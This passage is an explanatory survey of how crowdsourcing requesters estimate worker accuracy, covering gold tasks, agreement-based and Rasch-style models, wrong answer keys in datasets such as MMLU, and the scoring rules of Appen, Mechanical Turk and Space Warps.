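Each agreement rate has a margin of error because it comes from a limited number of items. The method calculates how much a small error in each rate would change the result, then combines the three effects, taking into account that all three rates come from the same answers. For B, whose ability is 0.8, an interval of plus or minus 0.1 takes about 176 ordinary tasks shared with A and C, compared with 61 gold tasks. For A, it takes about 240 ordinary tasks, compared with 35 gold tasks. The gap is smaller when the other workers are better, because agreeing with an excellent worker is almost the same as being right. Ordinary tasks provide weaker evidence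 than gold tasks, but the requester is already paying for those answers.

In simulations with three workers, Joglekar and colleagues compared the estimated error rates with the true ones. Their method and EM were both off by 5.5 percentage points on average after 200 tasks, and by about 3 after 500. Counting how often each worker disagreed with the majority was off by 6.4 points after 200 tasks and 6.3 after 500. With five workers, counting disagreements did better, but it was still off by 3 points after 500 tasks, compared with about 2 for the other methods.

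The first version of Joglekar and colleagues' method produced wider intervals than necessary and required every worker to do every task. In a later paper, they made the intervals up to 40% narrower and dropped that requirement. To assess one worker, the newer method forms several groups of three, preferring people who have many tasks in common, and gives more weight to the more precise groups.

The formula becomes unstable when two workers agree only about half the time, because the denominator is then close to zero. If B and C had agreed on 52 items instead of 62, A's estimated ability would have been 1.48. Because of this instability, some high-confidence intervals computed from real labels missed the true error rate too often. The intervals became much more reliable after the removal of workers who disagreed with the majority more than 40% of the time, nearly all of whom were probably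 guessing. The same problem arises for a newcomer who shares only ten items with any other worker, since chance alone can easily bring their agreement rate close to one half.

### Comparisons on real labels

More flexible models need more data. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* points out that methods based on the joint answers of three workers need many responses. With ten classes, three workers can give 1,000 combinations of labels, compared with 100 for two workers. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) found that the Dawid–Skene model tends to overfit and proposed models in which workers share part or all of a confusion table.

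Paun and colleagues compared three ways of modelling workers: one table for everybody (pooled), a separate table for each worker (unpooled), and separate tables shrunk towards the group (partially pooled). The results table below gives the proportion of inferred labels that matched gold and, in brackets, the correlation between workers' estimated accuracy and their accuracy on gold.

| Label collection | Majority vote | Pooled | Unpooled (Dawid–Skene) | Partially pooled |
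|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another, 164 workers | 90% (0.78) | 89% (0.84) | 92% (0.89) | 93% (0.90) |
| Order of two events, 76 workers | 94% (0.91) | 94% (0.93) | 94% (0.92) | 94% (0.92) |
| Word meanings, 34 workers | 99% (0.90) | 99% (0.90) | 99% (0.90) | 99% (0.90) |
| Phrase Detectives, 294 players | 88% (0.77) | 87% (0.75) | 94% (0.88) | 89% (0.76) |

On two of the four collections, the choice of model made no difference to the labels. On the sentence task, modelling workers individually improved the labels by two or three points but improved the assessment of the workers much more. Separate tables clearly beat shrinkage only on Phrase Detectives, the mixed pool discussed earlier. Majority voting may therefore be enough for a requester who mainly wants good labels, even when it would be a poor way to judge the workers.

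In a larger comparison, *Truth Inference at Scale* reached a similar conclusion about labels. Across 19 datasets, average accuracy was 82.0% for majority voting, 83.1% for the Dawid–Skene model and 83.5% for the best methods. Only the paper's own method, which gives each worker a single reliability value with a fairly strong prior, beat majority voting at the 2.5% significance level. More elaborate models helped mainly when items had three labels or fewer, or when many workers were unreliable. Most projects buy at least five labels per item from workers who have already passed some screening.

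Such projects have little left to gain. If workers have an average ability of 0.8 and make independent errors, a majority vote of five workers is right 94% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 99% of the time. Real votes are less accurate mostly because some items mislead many workers at once, and reweighting them rarely corrects an answer that nearly all of them got wrong.

### Adjusting the share of gold to the pool

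If ordinary tasks are a good guide to ability when most workers are reliable and a poor one when many are not, the share of gold tasks should depend on how reliable the pool is. In *CrowdEval*, Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues (2018) built a system on this principle. In each round, the system scores workers on gold tasks and on agreement with the majority, uses the scores to estimate what proportion of the pool is careless or malicious, and then sets the share of gold tasks for the next round.

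They tested it on 10,947 answers from 267 Mechanical Turk workers, who had judged whether web addresses belonged to reliable news sites. The researchers had told about 20% of the workers to behave maliciously in the first 12 rounds and about 50% in the last 13. The best share of gold tasks was zero in the first period and around 70% in the second. The adaptive system reduced the error in workers' estimated reliability by 59% compared with a system that always used 30% gold tasks and ignored agreement. Setting each worker's share from that worker's last score took six or seven rounds to react to the rise in malicious workers, because many workers had been away and their scores were out of date.

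This was a favourable test, because the bad behaviour began all at once and the system had already learned from past records how accurate each type of worker was. On yes-or-no tasks, agreement rates are the same whether four fifths or one fifth of the workers give the same wrong answers, so if the system started with no gold, it could not tell the two cases apart. Qiu and colleagues similarly proved that scoring workers against the majority can overestimate their average accuracy but never underestimate it. If seven out of ten workers get an item wrong, the majority answer is wrong and the seven count as correct. The researchers add extra gold to compensate, but keeping a small permanent share of gold would be safer than letting the share fall to zero.

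### When workers make the same mistakes

This can happen even when no worker is malicious. Suppose most workers misread an instruction that affects a fifth of the items. They are right 90% of the time on the other items but only 10% on these, so their true ability is 0.74. One careful worker reads the instruction correctly and is right 90% of the time on everything. Two workers who made the mistake agree on 82% of the items, while the careful worker agrees with each of them on only 69%. Joglekar and colleagues' formula then gives the two who misread the instruction an ability of 0.9 and the careful worker 0.74, the reverse of their true abilities. Collecting more ordinary labels narrows the intervals but leaves them around the wrong values.

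EM and all other methods that rely only on agreement have the same weakness. The students who all guessed prices too low are a real example, since comparing their guesses with each other could not have revealed the error.

Gold tasks can expose a shared mistake even when each worker answers very few of them. Suppose 100 of the workers who misread the instruction each answer one gold task, drawn at random from the same kinds of items as the real work. About 74 of the answers will be right, whereas the requester would have expected 90 based on how often the workers agree. A gap that large would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand times, even though a single answer reveals almost nothing about the worker who gave it. The check works only if the gold tasks include the items that workers misread. A requester who gave everyone the same gold task, or picked only clear-cut cases, could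 easily see 90 right answers and conclude that nothing was wrong.

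## Experiments on who fails gold tasks and why

In the calculations so far, a worker fails a gold quiz because of low ability or bad luck. But a worker can also fail because the gold tasks are hard, the job is new to them, or the answer key is wrong. Studies of real workers and answer keys give some idea of how much each cause matters.

Hard questions can make an ordinary pass mark too strict. Suppose a vocabulary quiz has eight gold questions with four options each and a 70% pass mark, which requires six right answers. The quiz removes more than 99% of people who guess, but also 68% of honest applicants who are right 60% of the time. A longer quiz would remove even more of these applicants, about 96% with 80 questions and the same pass mark.

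These applicants are below the 70% level, so they are not false removals, but their answers are still useful. If mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong options, a worker with ability 0.6 gets a log-odds weight of 1.50, slightly more than a worker with ability 0.8 gets on a yes-or-no task.

### Telling low skill from guessing

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, helps to distinguish honest people with low skill from guessers. It gives each worker a skill and each task a difficulty. If P is the probability of a right answer, then

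ln(P/(1 − P)) = skill − difficulty

A worker whose skill equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Skill depends only on the worker, while ability also depends on how difficult the tasks are. The table compares a worker with skill 1.5, a worker with skill 0, and someone who guesses among four options.

| Gold task | Skilled worker | Less skilled worker | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
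| Easy (difficulty −2) | 97% | 88% | 25% |
| Medium (difficulty 0) | 82% | 50% | 25% |
| Hard (difficulty 1) | 62% | 27% | 25% |

Missing the easy task multiplies the odds that a worker is the less skilled one by 4.1, while missing the hard task multiplies them by only 1.9. Missing the easy task also multiplies the odds that a worker is guessing, rather than honest but low-skilled, by 6.3, while missing the hard task hardly changes those odds.

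If two workers answer the same gold tasks and get the same number right, the Rasch model gives them the same estimated skill, regardless of which tasks they missed. Missing an easy task lowers the estimate more than missing a hard one, but getting the hard one right raises it more than getting the easy one right, and the two effects cancel exactly. The pattern of misses can still show whether a worker was trying.

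Suppose the gold set has four easy tasks and four hard ones, and two workers each get four right. A 70% pass mark removes both. The first worker gets all the easy tasks right and all the hard ones wrong, which is about 140 times as probable for a less skilled worker as for a guesser. The second gets two of each kind right, which is about three times as probable for a guesser as for a less skilled worker.

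The difficulty of the gold set determines what kind of people it excludes. For an applicant with ability 0.6 on the vocabulary quiz, making every gold question easier by one unit on the log-odds scale would raise the chance of getting at least six of eight right from 32% to 80%. Making every question harder by one unit would lower it to 3%. Someone guessing among four options has a 0.4% chance regardless of difficulty. Easy gold tasks are thus the best way to exclude guessers without excluding honest people, but they do little to distinguish skilled honest people from unskilled ones.

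The Rasch model has a weakness with multiple-choice tasks. As difficulty rises, the probability of a right answer falls towards zero, although anyone can guess right some of the time. The newer rating model in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, by Han and colleagues, corrects this by adding two quantities for each task. The probability of a right answer becomes

λ + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(−δ(α − β)))

where α is the worker's skill, β is the task's difficulty, λ is the probability of guessing right and δ is the task's discrimination, or how strongly the result depends on skill. The model also gives each worker separate skills for positive and negative items.

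Discrimination matters a great deal when choosing gold tasks. On a task with difficulty 0, no guessing and a discrimination of 2, the skilled worker from the table is right 95% of the time and the less skilled one 50%, so a miss multiplies the odds of low skill by about 10. With a discrimination of 0.2, the figures are 57% and 50%, and a miss is almost no evidence of low skill. Han and colleagues note that tasks with low discrimination are common in natural data, because the text or image may not contain a clear signal.

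Estimating three quantities per task requires many answers to that task. Ordinary tasks, with three or five labels each, have too few, but a gold task that hundreds of workers have answered has plenty, even if each worker has answered only a few gold tasks.

### How much difficulty varies in real tasks

Burrell and Schoenebeck, in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2023), examined whether tasks differed in difficulty in seven collections of yes-or-no labels. They split the tasks in each class into an easier half and a harder half by the share of workers who got them right. Luck alone would produce a gap between the halves even if all the tasks were equally hard. To measure that gap, they shuffled which answers belonged to which task 999 times and repeated the split each time.

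In 10 of the 14 classes, the real gap was larger than in any of the shuffles. For one class of bird photographs, accuracy differed by 27 percentage points between the halves, compared with about 13 in a typical shuffle. In a task about which of two events happened first, the gaps were no larger than expected by chance. Difficulty varies in most real jobs, but raw scores exaggerate the variation, just as short gold records exaggerate the differences between workers.

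Accuracy also depended on the true class in all seven collections. When workers judged whether tweets were positive or negative, the typical worker's accuracy on the two classes differed by 38 points, compared with about 10 in shuffled data. For the bird photographs, the difference was 41 points, compared with 6 in shuffled data. Workers differed in which class they found harder, so a gold set with mostly one class will underrate some people and overrate others. With only three or four gold tasks per worker, this will happen often unless the requester balances the classes.

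### Learning and drift

Tasks vary in difficulty, so a worker's score depends on which ones they get and, if they are still learning, on when they get them. Suppose a newcomer is right 70% of the time on the first five tasks and 90% of the time afterwards. On a quiz that requires four correct answers out of five, they would fail 47% of the time if they took it at the start, but 8% of the time if they took it after five unscored practice tasks.

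How often workers improve this much is less clear. In the photograph project described earlier, the accuracy of workers who stayed for at least 100 pages hardly changed. In their study of visible gold, Hettiachchi and colleagues divided the face-drawing answers into three groups by their position in a worker's sequence. Quality fell over time when workers got no gold tasks or got them all at the start, but it stayed steady when gold tasks continued throughout the job.

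The images came in random order, so later images were not systematically harder. But the study can't show exactly why continued gold helped. Workers saw their results after each gold task, which taught them what they had missed, and they were also warned that poor results could exclude them from future work. Many left after a few tasks when they met these checks. If the weaker workers were the ones who left, average quality would hold up even if every remaining worker became less accurate.

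The decline does not show in the averages for the whole job. Box accuracy averaged 75.5 on a 100-point scale with both up-front gold and regular gold, compared with 73.7 without gold. For a worker who stays for hundreds of tasks, the later results matter more than these averages.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried a schedule in which gold tasks become less frequent. They placed gold tasks at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on up to the 50th task, and after that made one task in 20 gold. Over 100 tasks this uses about 11 gold tasks, compared with 20 under the regular schedule, and quality stayed just as steady. This supports spacing out gold tasks as the square-root rule suggests, provided that the gaps eventually stop growing.

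Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, tested the timing of gold tasks using past answers from 49 workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Each worker had given 134 answers on average. A model predicted whether each worker's next answer would be right. One version learned from a block of gold answers at the start. The other learned from ten at the start and the rest spread over the worker's later tasks.

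| Gold answers per worker | All at the start | Ten at the start, the rest spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| 25 | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| 40 | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| 60 | 75.2% | 75.9% |

The figures are the share of correct predictions. Spreading out the gold tasks helped when there were fewer than 25 gold answers and made little difference with more. It helped most for workers whose pattern of right and wrong answers changed a lot over time. But with 15 gold answers, both versions were only slightly better than chance, so a short record is a poor guide to a worker's next answer, even with a model that allows for change.

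Jung and Lease got a larger improvement by using answers to tasks without a gold key. They entered each of these answers twice, once as right and once as wrong, and weighted each copy by a cautious estimate of its probability based on the worker's latest gold accuracy. The weight dropped to a half, then a third, and so on, the further back the last gold task was. With 15 gold answers spread out, this raised the share of correct predictions from 58.6% to 61.8%. One more gold answer typically added 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

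All 49 workers had given at least 20 answers, because the researchers excluded anyone with fewer. The results therefore describe people who had stayed for a while, and are little help in judging whether a newcomer's first two mistakes are beginner's errors. A requester who suspects they are can add practice tasks, which is safer than guessing how much to discount early mistakes.

### What a qualification quiz selects for

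Some requesters combine practice with a strict quiz. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage test to find Mechanical Turk workers who could judge document summaries. Applicants first read worked examples and explained the instructions in their own words. They then rated three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary was free of repetition and whether everything in it was true to the article. The researchers compared these ratings with their own. As an attention check, the last summary also included an instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers.

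Of 200 applicants, 62 failed the attention check and 112 passed it but made more than one mistake. Eight made no mistakes and 18 made one, so 26 people, or 13%, went on to the second stage. There they had to rate 40 summaries on ten pages, which took about an hour. Seven never started and another seven stopped partway, leaving 12 people. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker recruited.

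Allowing only one mistake is strict. On the first two summaries alone, someone who answers such questions correctly 90% of the time would have a 34% chance of making two or more mistakes in 12 answers. The test therefore probably turned away some capable people by chance. The number is unknown because the researchers did not retest those who failed.

The recruits agreed with each other more than untested workers did. In a follow-up job, workers scored how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.53 among the eight of the 12 recruits who finished the job and 0.08 among 276 workers who had not taken the test.

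The quiz clearly found recruits who worked in similar ways, but there is no good evidence that they worked correctly. On a random sample of 50 questions from the follow-up job, the correlation between their scores and the experts' was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to fairly good agreement. The AI model GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts on the same sample, so the experts' scores were not just noise. The quiz had also tested yes-or-no judgements, while the follow-up job asked for scores from 1 to 5, and ability on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

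The study also offers a small test of whether workers are less consistent at first. When Zhang and colleagues left out the first two of the ten pages in the second stage, agreement among the workers barely changed. But these workers had already gone through training and a quiz, so they would have made their beginner's mistakes earlier.

One recruit passed the quiz with a single mistake and then submitted most of the second-stage pages in less time than it takes to read the articles. Removing this person raised agreement in the group from 0.40 to 0.45.

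Many requesters use a cheaper filter, a minimum number of previously approved tasks. This number doesn't directly measure accuracy, and newcomers can't meet the minimum however good they are. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found that 5,000 approved tasks was a common requirement. From workers' posts in online forums, he estimated that reaching 5,000 takes about 2.25 months, mostly on poorly paid work.

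To find out whether such a high number is necessary, Kummerfeld recruited workers in 15 groups with different numbers of approved tasks and different approval rates. The workers rated the mood of sentences and marked every phrase in a text that referred to either of two people or things. In groups with an approval rate below 99%, fewer than a quarter of the workers did acceptable work on the marking task. Among groups with higher approval rates, those with more approved tasks did better at marking phrases, but their mood ratings did not improve steadily.

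Each group had only about 15 workers, so the comparisons between groups are rough. If 9 out of 15 do acceptable work, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 36% to 80%. In the phrase-marking job, 216 workers finished, while 657 opened it and gave up, and more gave up in the groups that scored best. Some of the apparent advantage of experience may therefore come from experienced workers knowing when to leave a job they would do badly.

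In a follow-up, Kummerfeld required only 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Of 92 workers, 60 (65%) did acceptable work on the phrase-marking job. Zhang and colleagues set almost the same entry conditions, and 31% of their applicants failed the attention check. A lower entry threshold can thus work for some jobs, but requesters still need to check the people it lets in. Kummerfeld recommends opening a short paid task to almost anyone, then giving the full job to those who do it well.

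### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes the worker is right and the gold answer is wrong. If a share e of yes-or-no gold tasks have wrong keys, a worker of ability p has an expected score of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The second term appears because workers get credit for mistakes on wrongly keyed tasks. With 5% wrong keys, a worker of ability 0.90 scores 0.86 on average. This lowers the chance of passing a 4-of-5 quiz from 92% to 85%. Extra gold tasks don't solve the problem, since the chance of passing a 16-of-20 quiz also falls, from 96% to 86%. Wrong keys lower the scores only of workers who know the answers, since someone who guesses still scores 0.5.

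A wrong answer key does more damage in a fixed quiz because it affects every applicant. If one of the five keys is wrong, a worker of ability 0.9 passes the 4-of-5 quiz only 69% of the time, while guessers still pass 19% of the time.

Wrong keys also weaken the evidence from easy gold tasks. In the earlier example, where 10% of workers guess and capable workers get easy tasks right 98% of the time, a single miss multiplied the odds that a worker was guessing by 25 and raised the probability from 10% to 74%. If 5% of the keys are wrong, capable workers appear to miss 6.8% of the tasks instead of 2%. A miss then multiplies the odds by only about 7 and raises the probability to 45%.

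The best recent measurements of how often answer keys are wrong come from the question sets that developers use to test AI models, the best known of which is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example of a wrong key, for a question that asks which of four events is a biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things. The answer marked correct is the destruction of the ozone layer, although another option is a sudden fall in the supply of animals for food.

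*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that experts rechecked questions from every subject and found many errors, from copying mistakes to unclear questions. The errors were unevenly distributed across subjects, and 57% of the virology questions they checked had one. A gold set from a single specialised source could therefore have a much higher error rate than average.

In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance used agreement among AI models to find wrong answer keys in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from three companies. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the researchers could not settle the other six.

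Those 63 questions are 1.2% of the total, but the method misses many errors. The earlier expert review had already corrected 85 keys, and the models unanimously opposed 34 of them, or 40%. If the models catch the same share of all wrong keys, there would be about 63/0.4, or 158, wrong keys, which is 2.9% of the questions. This estimate assumes that the experts and the models tend to find different errors. If both find the same obvious ones, the true number is higher.

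The share of wrong keys varies even more among smaller sets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam and none among 48 questions from two other exams. Editing a question can also make its key wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a question whose key was correct until someone expanded the options from four to ten. The key then gave 198.7 metres instead of 209.1. A requester who rewords gold tasks to stop workers from recognising them risks introducing the same kind of error.

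A gold task with a wrong answer key can look like a hard task, because most people miss both. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 50,000 questions about images from the VQA v2 dataset and counted an official answer as disputed if at most three of ten people had given it. Of all the answers, 13% were disputed, compared with 53% for the questions that every AI model failed. A requester who tries to find the best workers by picking gold tasks that most workers miss may therefore be picking the tasks most likely to have wrong keys.

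A wrong key is much easier to detect than a poor worker, because many workers answer each gold task. If 20 workers with ability 0.85 answer a yes-or-no gold task, about three will be marked wrong when the key is right, and about 17 when it is wrong. When most workers miss a gold task, the requester should have an expert check it, since a widely misread instruction would produce the same result. If the key is wrong, the requester needs to correct the scores of everyone who answered the task, including workers already removed. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that workers can report such errors themselves when they can see the gold answers, but not when the gold is hidden.

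## How platforms in use score and remove workers

Appen, a labelling company that bought the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower) in 2019, relies mainly on a pass mark. Workers who fall below it lose access to the job, but they can return if they failed because of a gold answer that the requester has since corrected. Space Warps, a volunteer astronomy project, adjusted how much each person's answers counted and removed nobody. Meta has used a model that estimates each worker's accuracy separately for different kinds of item.

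### Appen's rules in 2026

Appen's guide to test questions in Quality Flow, one of its labelling systems, describes how a requester sets up gold tasks, which Appen calls "test questions". The requester picks some items from the dataset and enters the correct answer to each, with a reason. The requester then decides how many to use in the entry quiz, how many to mix into the pages of ordinary work, and what minimum accuracy to require. Workers must reach that accuracy to pass the quiz and maintain it for as long as they work on the job.

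In April, according to Appen's *Product Release Notes* (2026), the company made one gold task per page the default and began to accept any quiz pass mark from 0% to 100%. Work now also stops by default when a worker runs out of gold tasks. Each worker sees a gold task only once, so the size of the gold set limits how much one person can do. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold tasks. With 60 gold tasks, a ten-question quiz and ten items per page, a worker could complete 50 pages, or 450 ordinary items and 50 gold ones. The worker's answers to all 60 gold tasks would be enough to estimate an ability of 0.8 to within about 0.1.

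But the pass mark applies long before the record reaches that length. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a worker gets eight out of ten in the quiz. If the quiz counts towards the running score, a miss on any of the next four gold tasks takes the worker below 80%. A worker with ability 0.85 has a 48% chance of missing at least one of those four. If the quiz didn't count, the rule would be even harsher, because a miss on the first page would give a score of zero.

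A worker who gets one part of a multi-part gold task wrong gets the whole task wrong, so someone who answers each of five parts correctly 95% of the time gets only 77% of the tasks right. Appen therefore advises requesters with long forms to check only some of the parts and to vary which ones. It also recommends accepting more than one answer to subjective questions, such as both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" when the task is to rate the mood of a tweet.

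When workers get a gold task wrong, they normally see the correct answer and the requester's reason for it. The requester can hide the answers to some gold tasks, so workers never learn that those tasks were gold. This makes it harder for workers to share answers, but it also keeps them from learning from their mistakes on those tasks.

On Appen, workers who think a gold task is wrong or unfair can contest it and explain why. The requester sees the share of workers who missed each gold task and the share who contested it. If too many workers miss and contest the gold tasks, Appen pauses the job and emails the requester, who can correct a task, disable it or mark it as reviewed and valid. Correcting a task changes the scores of the workers who answered it, and those who had failed because of that task can go back to work.

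This is a good remedy for wrong answer keys, although it depends on removed workers returning to a job they may have given up on. It doesn't help a capable worker who made two or three careless mistakes on gold tasks with correct answer keys.

Appen can also stop workers for submitting pages too quickly, regardless of their gold answers. According to the May 2026 edition of Appen's *Product Release Notes*, requesters can now set a minimum time per page. Workers who submit a page faster than that are flagged and get no new work until someone removes the flag. For jobs without gold tasks, Appen's *Calculating Worker Agreement with Aggregate (Wawa)* describes a score based on how often a worker's answers match the combined answers. A worker who matches on four items out of six scores 67%. This score has the weaknesses of majority agreement described earlier.

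### How Appen weights the votes

Appen weights the answers of workers who stay above the pass mark by their trust score, which is their accuracy on gold tasks. It adds up the trust scores behind each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* gives an example in which eight workers choose between beef, chicken and veggie for a burrito. The trust scores add up to 4.47 for beef, 1.86 for chicken and 0.92 for veggie, so Appen chooses beef. The confidence is 0.62, which is the beef total divided by the sum of all three.

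No trust score can exceed 1, so these totals must come from five, two and one workers. An unweighted vote would have given beef 5/8, or 0.63, almost the same. On yes-or-no items, the weights usually can't change the result. With three votes and a pass mark above 50%, any two workers outweigh the third, and with five votes and a pass mark above 67%, any three outweigh the other two. Log-odds weights would give an excellent worker much more influence. Trust scores also don't depend on how many answers were scored, so a worker with 10 right out of 10 counts for slightly more than one with 58 out of 60.

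The confidence score measures agreement, not the probability that the answer is right. If all eight workers had ability 0.9 and made independent errors, their votes would make beef more than 99.9% likely. But three or more of them would be wrong on the same item only about 4% of the time, so a split like this may mean that the item is harder than the gold tasks.

### What Appen's older help pages add

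Several older Appen help pages describe harsher consequences. The *Guide To* test question settings says that the platform removes a worker from the job and discards all their answers if their accuracy drops below the minimum at any time. *Quality Management* adds that the platform replaces those answers with answers from workers who have stayed above the minimum. *Frequently Asked Questions* states that workers who fail the quiz are not paid and can never work on that job. The 2026 guide is milder on some points and less definite on others.

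| Rule | 2026 guide and release notes | Older help pages |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the quiz | The requester chooses | One page of items, unless the requester changes it |
| Workers who fail | They can continue if the requester corrects or disables the gold tasks they missed | Those who fail the quiz can never work on the job |
| Answers from workers who fall below the minimum | The requester can have them removed | The platform discards them all and collects new ones |
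| A worker runs out of gold tasks | Work stops, unless the requester allows it to go on | Work stops |

When a platform discards all the answers of any worker who scores below the minimum, a single gold task can decide whether any of those answers count. Suppose a worker has given 200 ordinary answers and got 16 of 20 gold tasks right. If the minimum is 80%, each ordinary answer still counts with a weight of 0.80. If the worker misses the next gold task, the score falls to 76% and the platform discards all 200 answers, although about 150 of them are probably correct. Replacing them costs money, and Appen lists an unexpectedly large number of discarded answers as one reason a job can exceed its estimated cost.

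### Mechanical Turk's known-answer policy

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the source of workers for many of the experiments described earlier, let requesters set a rule for judging work one page at a time. Its *Review Policy Use Cases*, written for a version of the programming interface that Amazon planned to shut down in 2019, gives the example of checking photos for inappropriate content. Each page held 20 photos, five of them with known answers. If the worker got at least four of the five right, the requester used the answers to the other 15. Otherwise, the system offered the page to another worker, up to a maximum of three.

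As calculated earlier, a worker with ability 0.9 fails a 4-of-5 test 8% of the time. Under this policy, however, such a worker lost about eight pages in every hundred to bad luck rather than the whole job. The drawback was that the rule ignored results from earlier pages. Someone with hundreds of correct gold answers faced the same test on the next page as a newcomer, and a person guessing on yes-or-no photos would still have had about 19 pages in a hundred accepted.

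In a second example, three workers labeled each page. The system automatically approved the work of those who got four of the five known answers right. It left out the other workers' labels when measuring agreement on the remaining 15 photos. A requester could therefore ignore a poor page without rejecting it or excluding the worker.

Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), requesters then had 30 days to approve or reject the work they had received, after which the system approved the rest. Amazon's other labelling services also lost access to these workers. Requesters who move to another platform can't assume that the new workers resemble the old ones, so they may need to replace any prior they learned from Mechanical Turk.

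### Space Warps

Space Warps asked volunteers to search photographs of the sky for gravitational lenses, which are massive objects such as galaxies that bend the light of something behind them into arcs or multiple images. In its first search, about 37,000 people gave 11 million answers on some 430,000 images over eight months (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*). Volunteers clicked on anything that looked like a lens, or moved on if they saw none.

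The gold tasks were training images. Half of them contained a simulated lens, and experts had checked that the other half contained none. Training images made up 40% of a volunteer's first 20 images, 30% of the next 20, 20% of the 20 after that and 10% from then on, so a volunteer saw about nine of each kind in the first 60. After each training image, a message told the volunteer whether they had been right.

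For every volunteer, the software kept a confusion matrix with two free entries, the probability of marking an image that contains a lens and the probability of passing over an empty one. Both started at 0.5. At those values a volunteer is as likely to mark an empty image as a real lens, so a newcomer's answers had no effect. Each training image then updated one of the two entries according to the formula

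(number right + 1) / (number seen + 2)

This is the posterior mean under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). An answer on an ordinary image multiplied the odds that the image contained a lens by a factor that depended on the volunteer's matrix. The table shows these factors for some possible records.

| Training images right so far | Probability of marking a lens | Probability of passing over an empty image | A mark multiplies the odds by | No mark multiplies the odds by |
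|---|---|---|---|---|
| None seen yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 1 lenses | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| 0 of 2 lenses, 2 of 2 empty | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 lenses, 2 of 2 empty | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 7 of 9 lenses, 8 of 9 empty | 0.73 | 0.82 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 47 of 50 lenses, 48 of 50 empty | 0.92 | 0.94 | 16 | 0.08 |

The volunteer in the third row has missed both lenses and passed over both empty images, which is what someone who never clicks on anything would do. The software gives this person's answers no weight, but the person can carry on and will gain influence by spotting lenses later. (The software also allowed for uncertainty in the matrix by averaging over several random draws, which the table leaves out.)

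Each image started with a probability of 0.0002 of containing a lens, or odds of 1 to 4,999, because the researchers expected about 100 lenses in the whole survey. Suppose the first person to see an image is the volunteer who got 7 of 9 lenses and 8 of 9 empty images right. If the volunteer marks the image, this multiplies the odds by 0.727/0.182, or 4, giving odds of 4 to 4,999 and a probability of 0.0008. If the volunteer passes over it, this multiplies the odds by 0.273/0.818, or one third, and the probability falls to 0.00007.

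Each later answer updates the probability in the same way. An image became a candidate when its probability passed 0.95, and the project retired it when the probability fell below one in ten million. With volunteers like this one, nine marks in a row would make an image a candidate and seven passes in a row would retire it. In the real search, images typically needed about ten answers to reach either limit.

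To test whether the learning helped, Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with both entries fixed at 0.75 for everybody, which amounts to an unweighted vote. That vote never found more than 80% of the simulated lenses, while the learning system found over 90% with very few false alarms. The starting values mattered little as long as the software kept updating them, since starting everyone at 0.75 was only slightly worse than starting at 0.5.

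These results come from the same training images that the software used to score the volunteers, and the researchers had chosen simulated lenses that were fairly easy to see. Real lenses were harder to find. The search produced 29 promising new lens candidates but recovered only about 65% of the lenses that astronomers already knew of in the images it covered, according to a second *Space Warps* paper (More, Verma and colleagues, 2015). Using only expert volunteers' answers would have raised this share to 80% but also produced more false candidates.

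### Who did the useful work

Marshall and colleagues measured a volunteer's skill as the information, in bits, that one answer provides about an image with an even chance of containing a lens. Skill ranges from 0 for someone who answers at random to 1 for a perfect volunteer. The volunteer in the worked example has a skill of 0.23. The average was 0.04, partly because many people left before the software had learned much about them. A volunteer's contribution is the sum of their skill over all the ordinary images they classified.

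Skill was much more widely spread than contribution. The most skilled 20% of volunteers had about 80% of the total skill, but 1% of volunteers (375 people) made 90% of the contribution. People who had seen fewer than ten training images had about as much total skill as those who had seen more. Thousands of volunteers were skilled enough to contribute a lot but classified fewer images.

In Space Warps, a volunteer who missed the lenses in two early training images lost influence for a while, but could regain it by classifying later training images correctly. A strict quiz would have turned away some of these volunteers before they had learned what a gravitational lens looks like, and the project would have collected no more evidence of their ability.

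Gradual weighting also had a drawback. In a random sample of missed simulated lenses, about 60% seemed to have been lost to noise from many small, almost random updates by inexperienced volunteers. Giving these volunteers low weights reduced the noise but did not eliminate it. Marshall and colleagues suggest sending doubtful images to more skilled volunteers.

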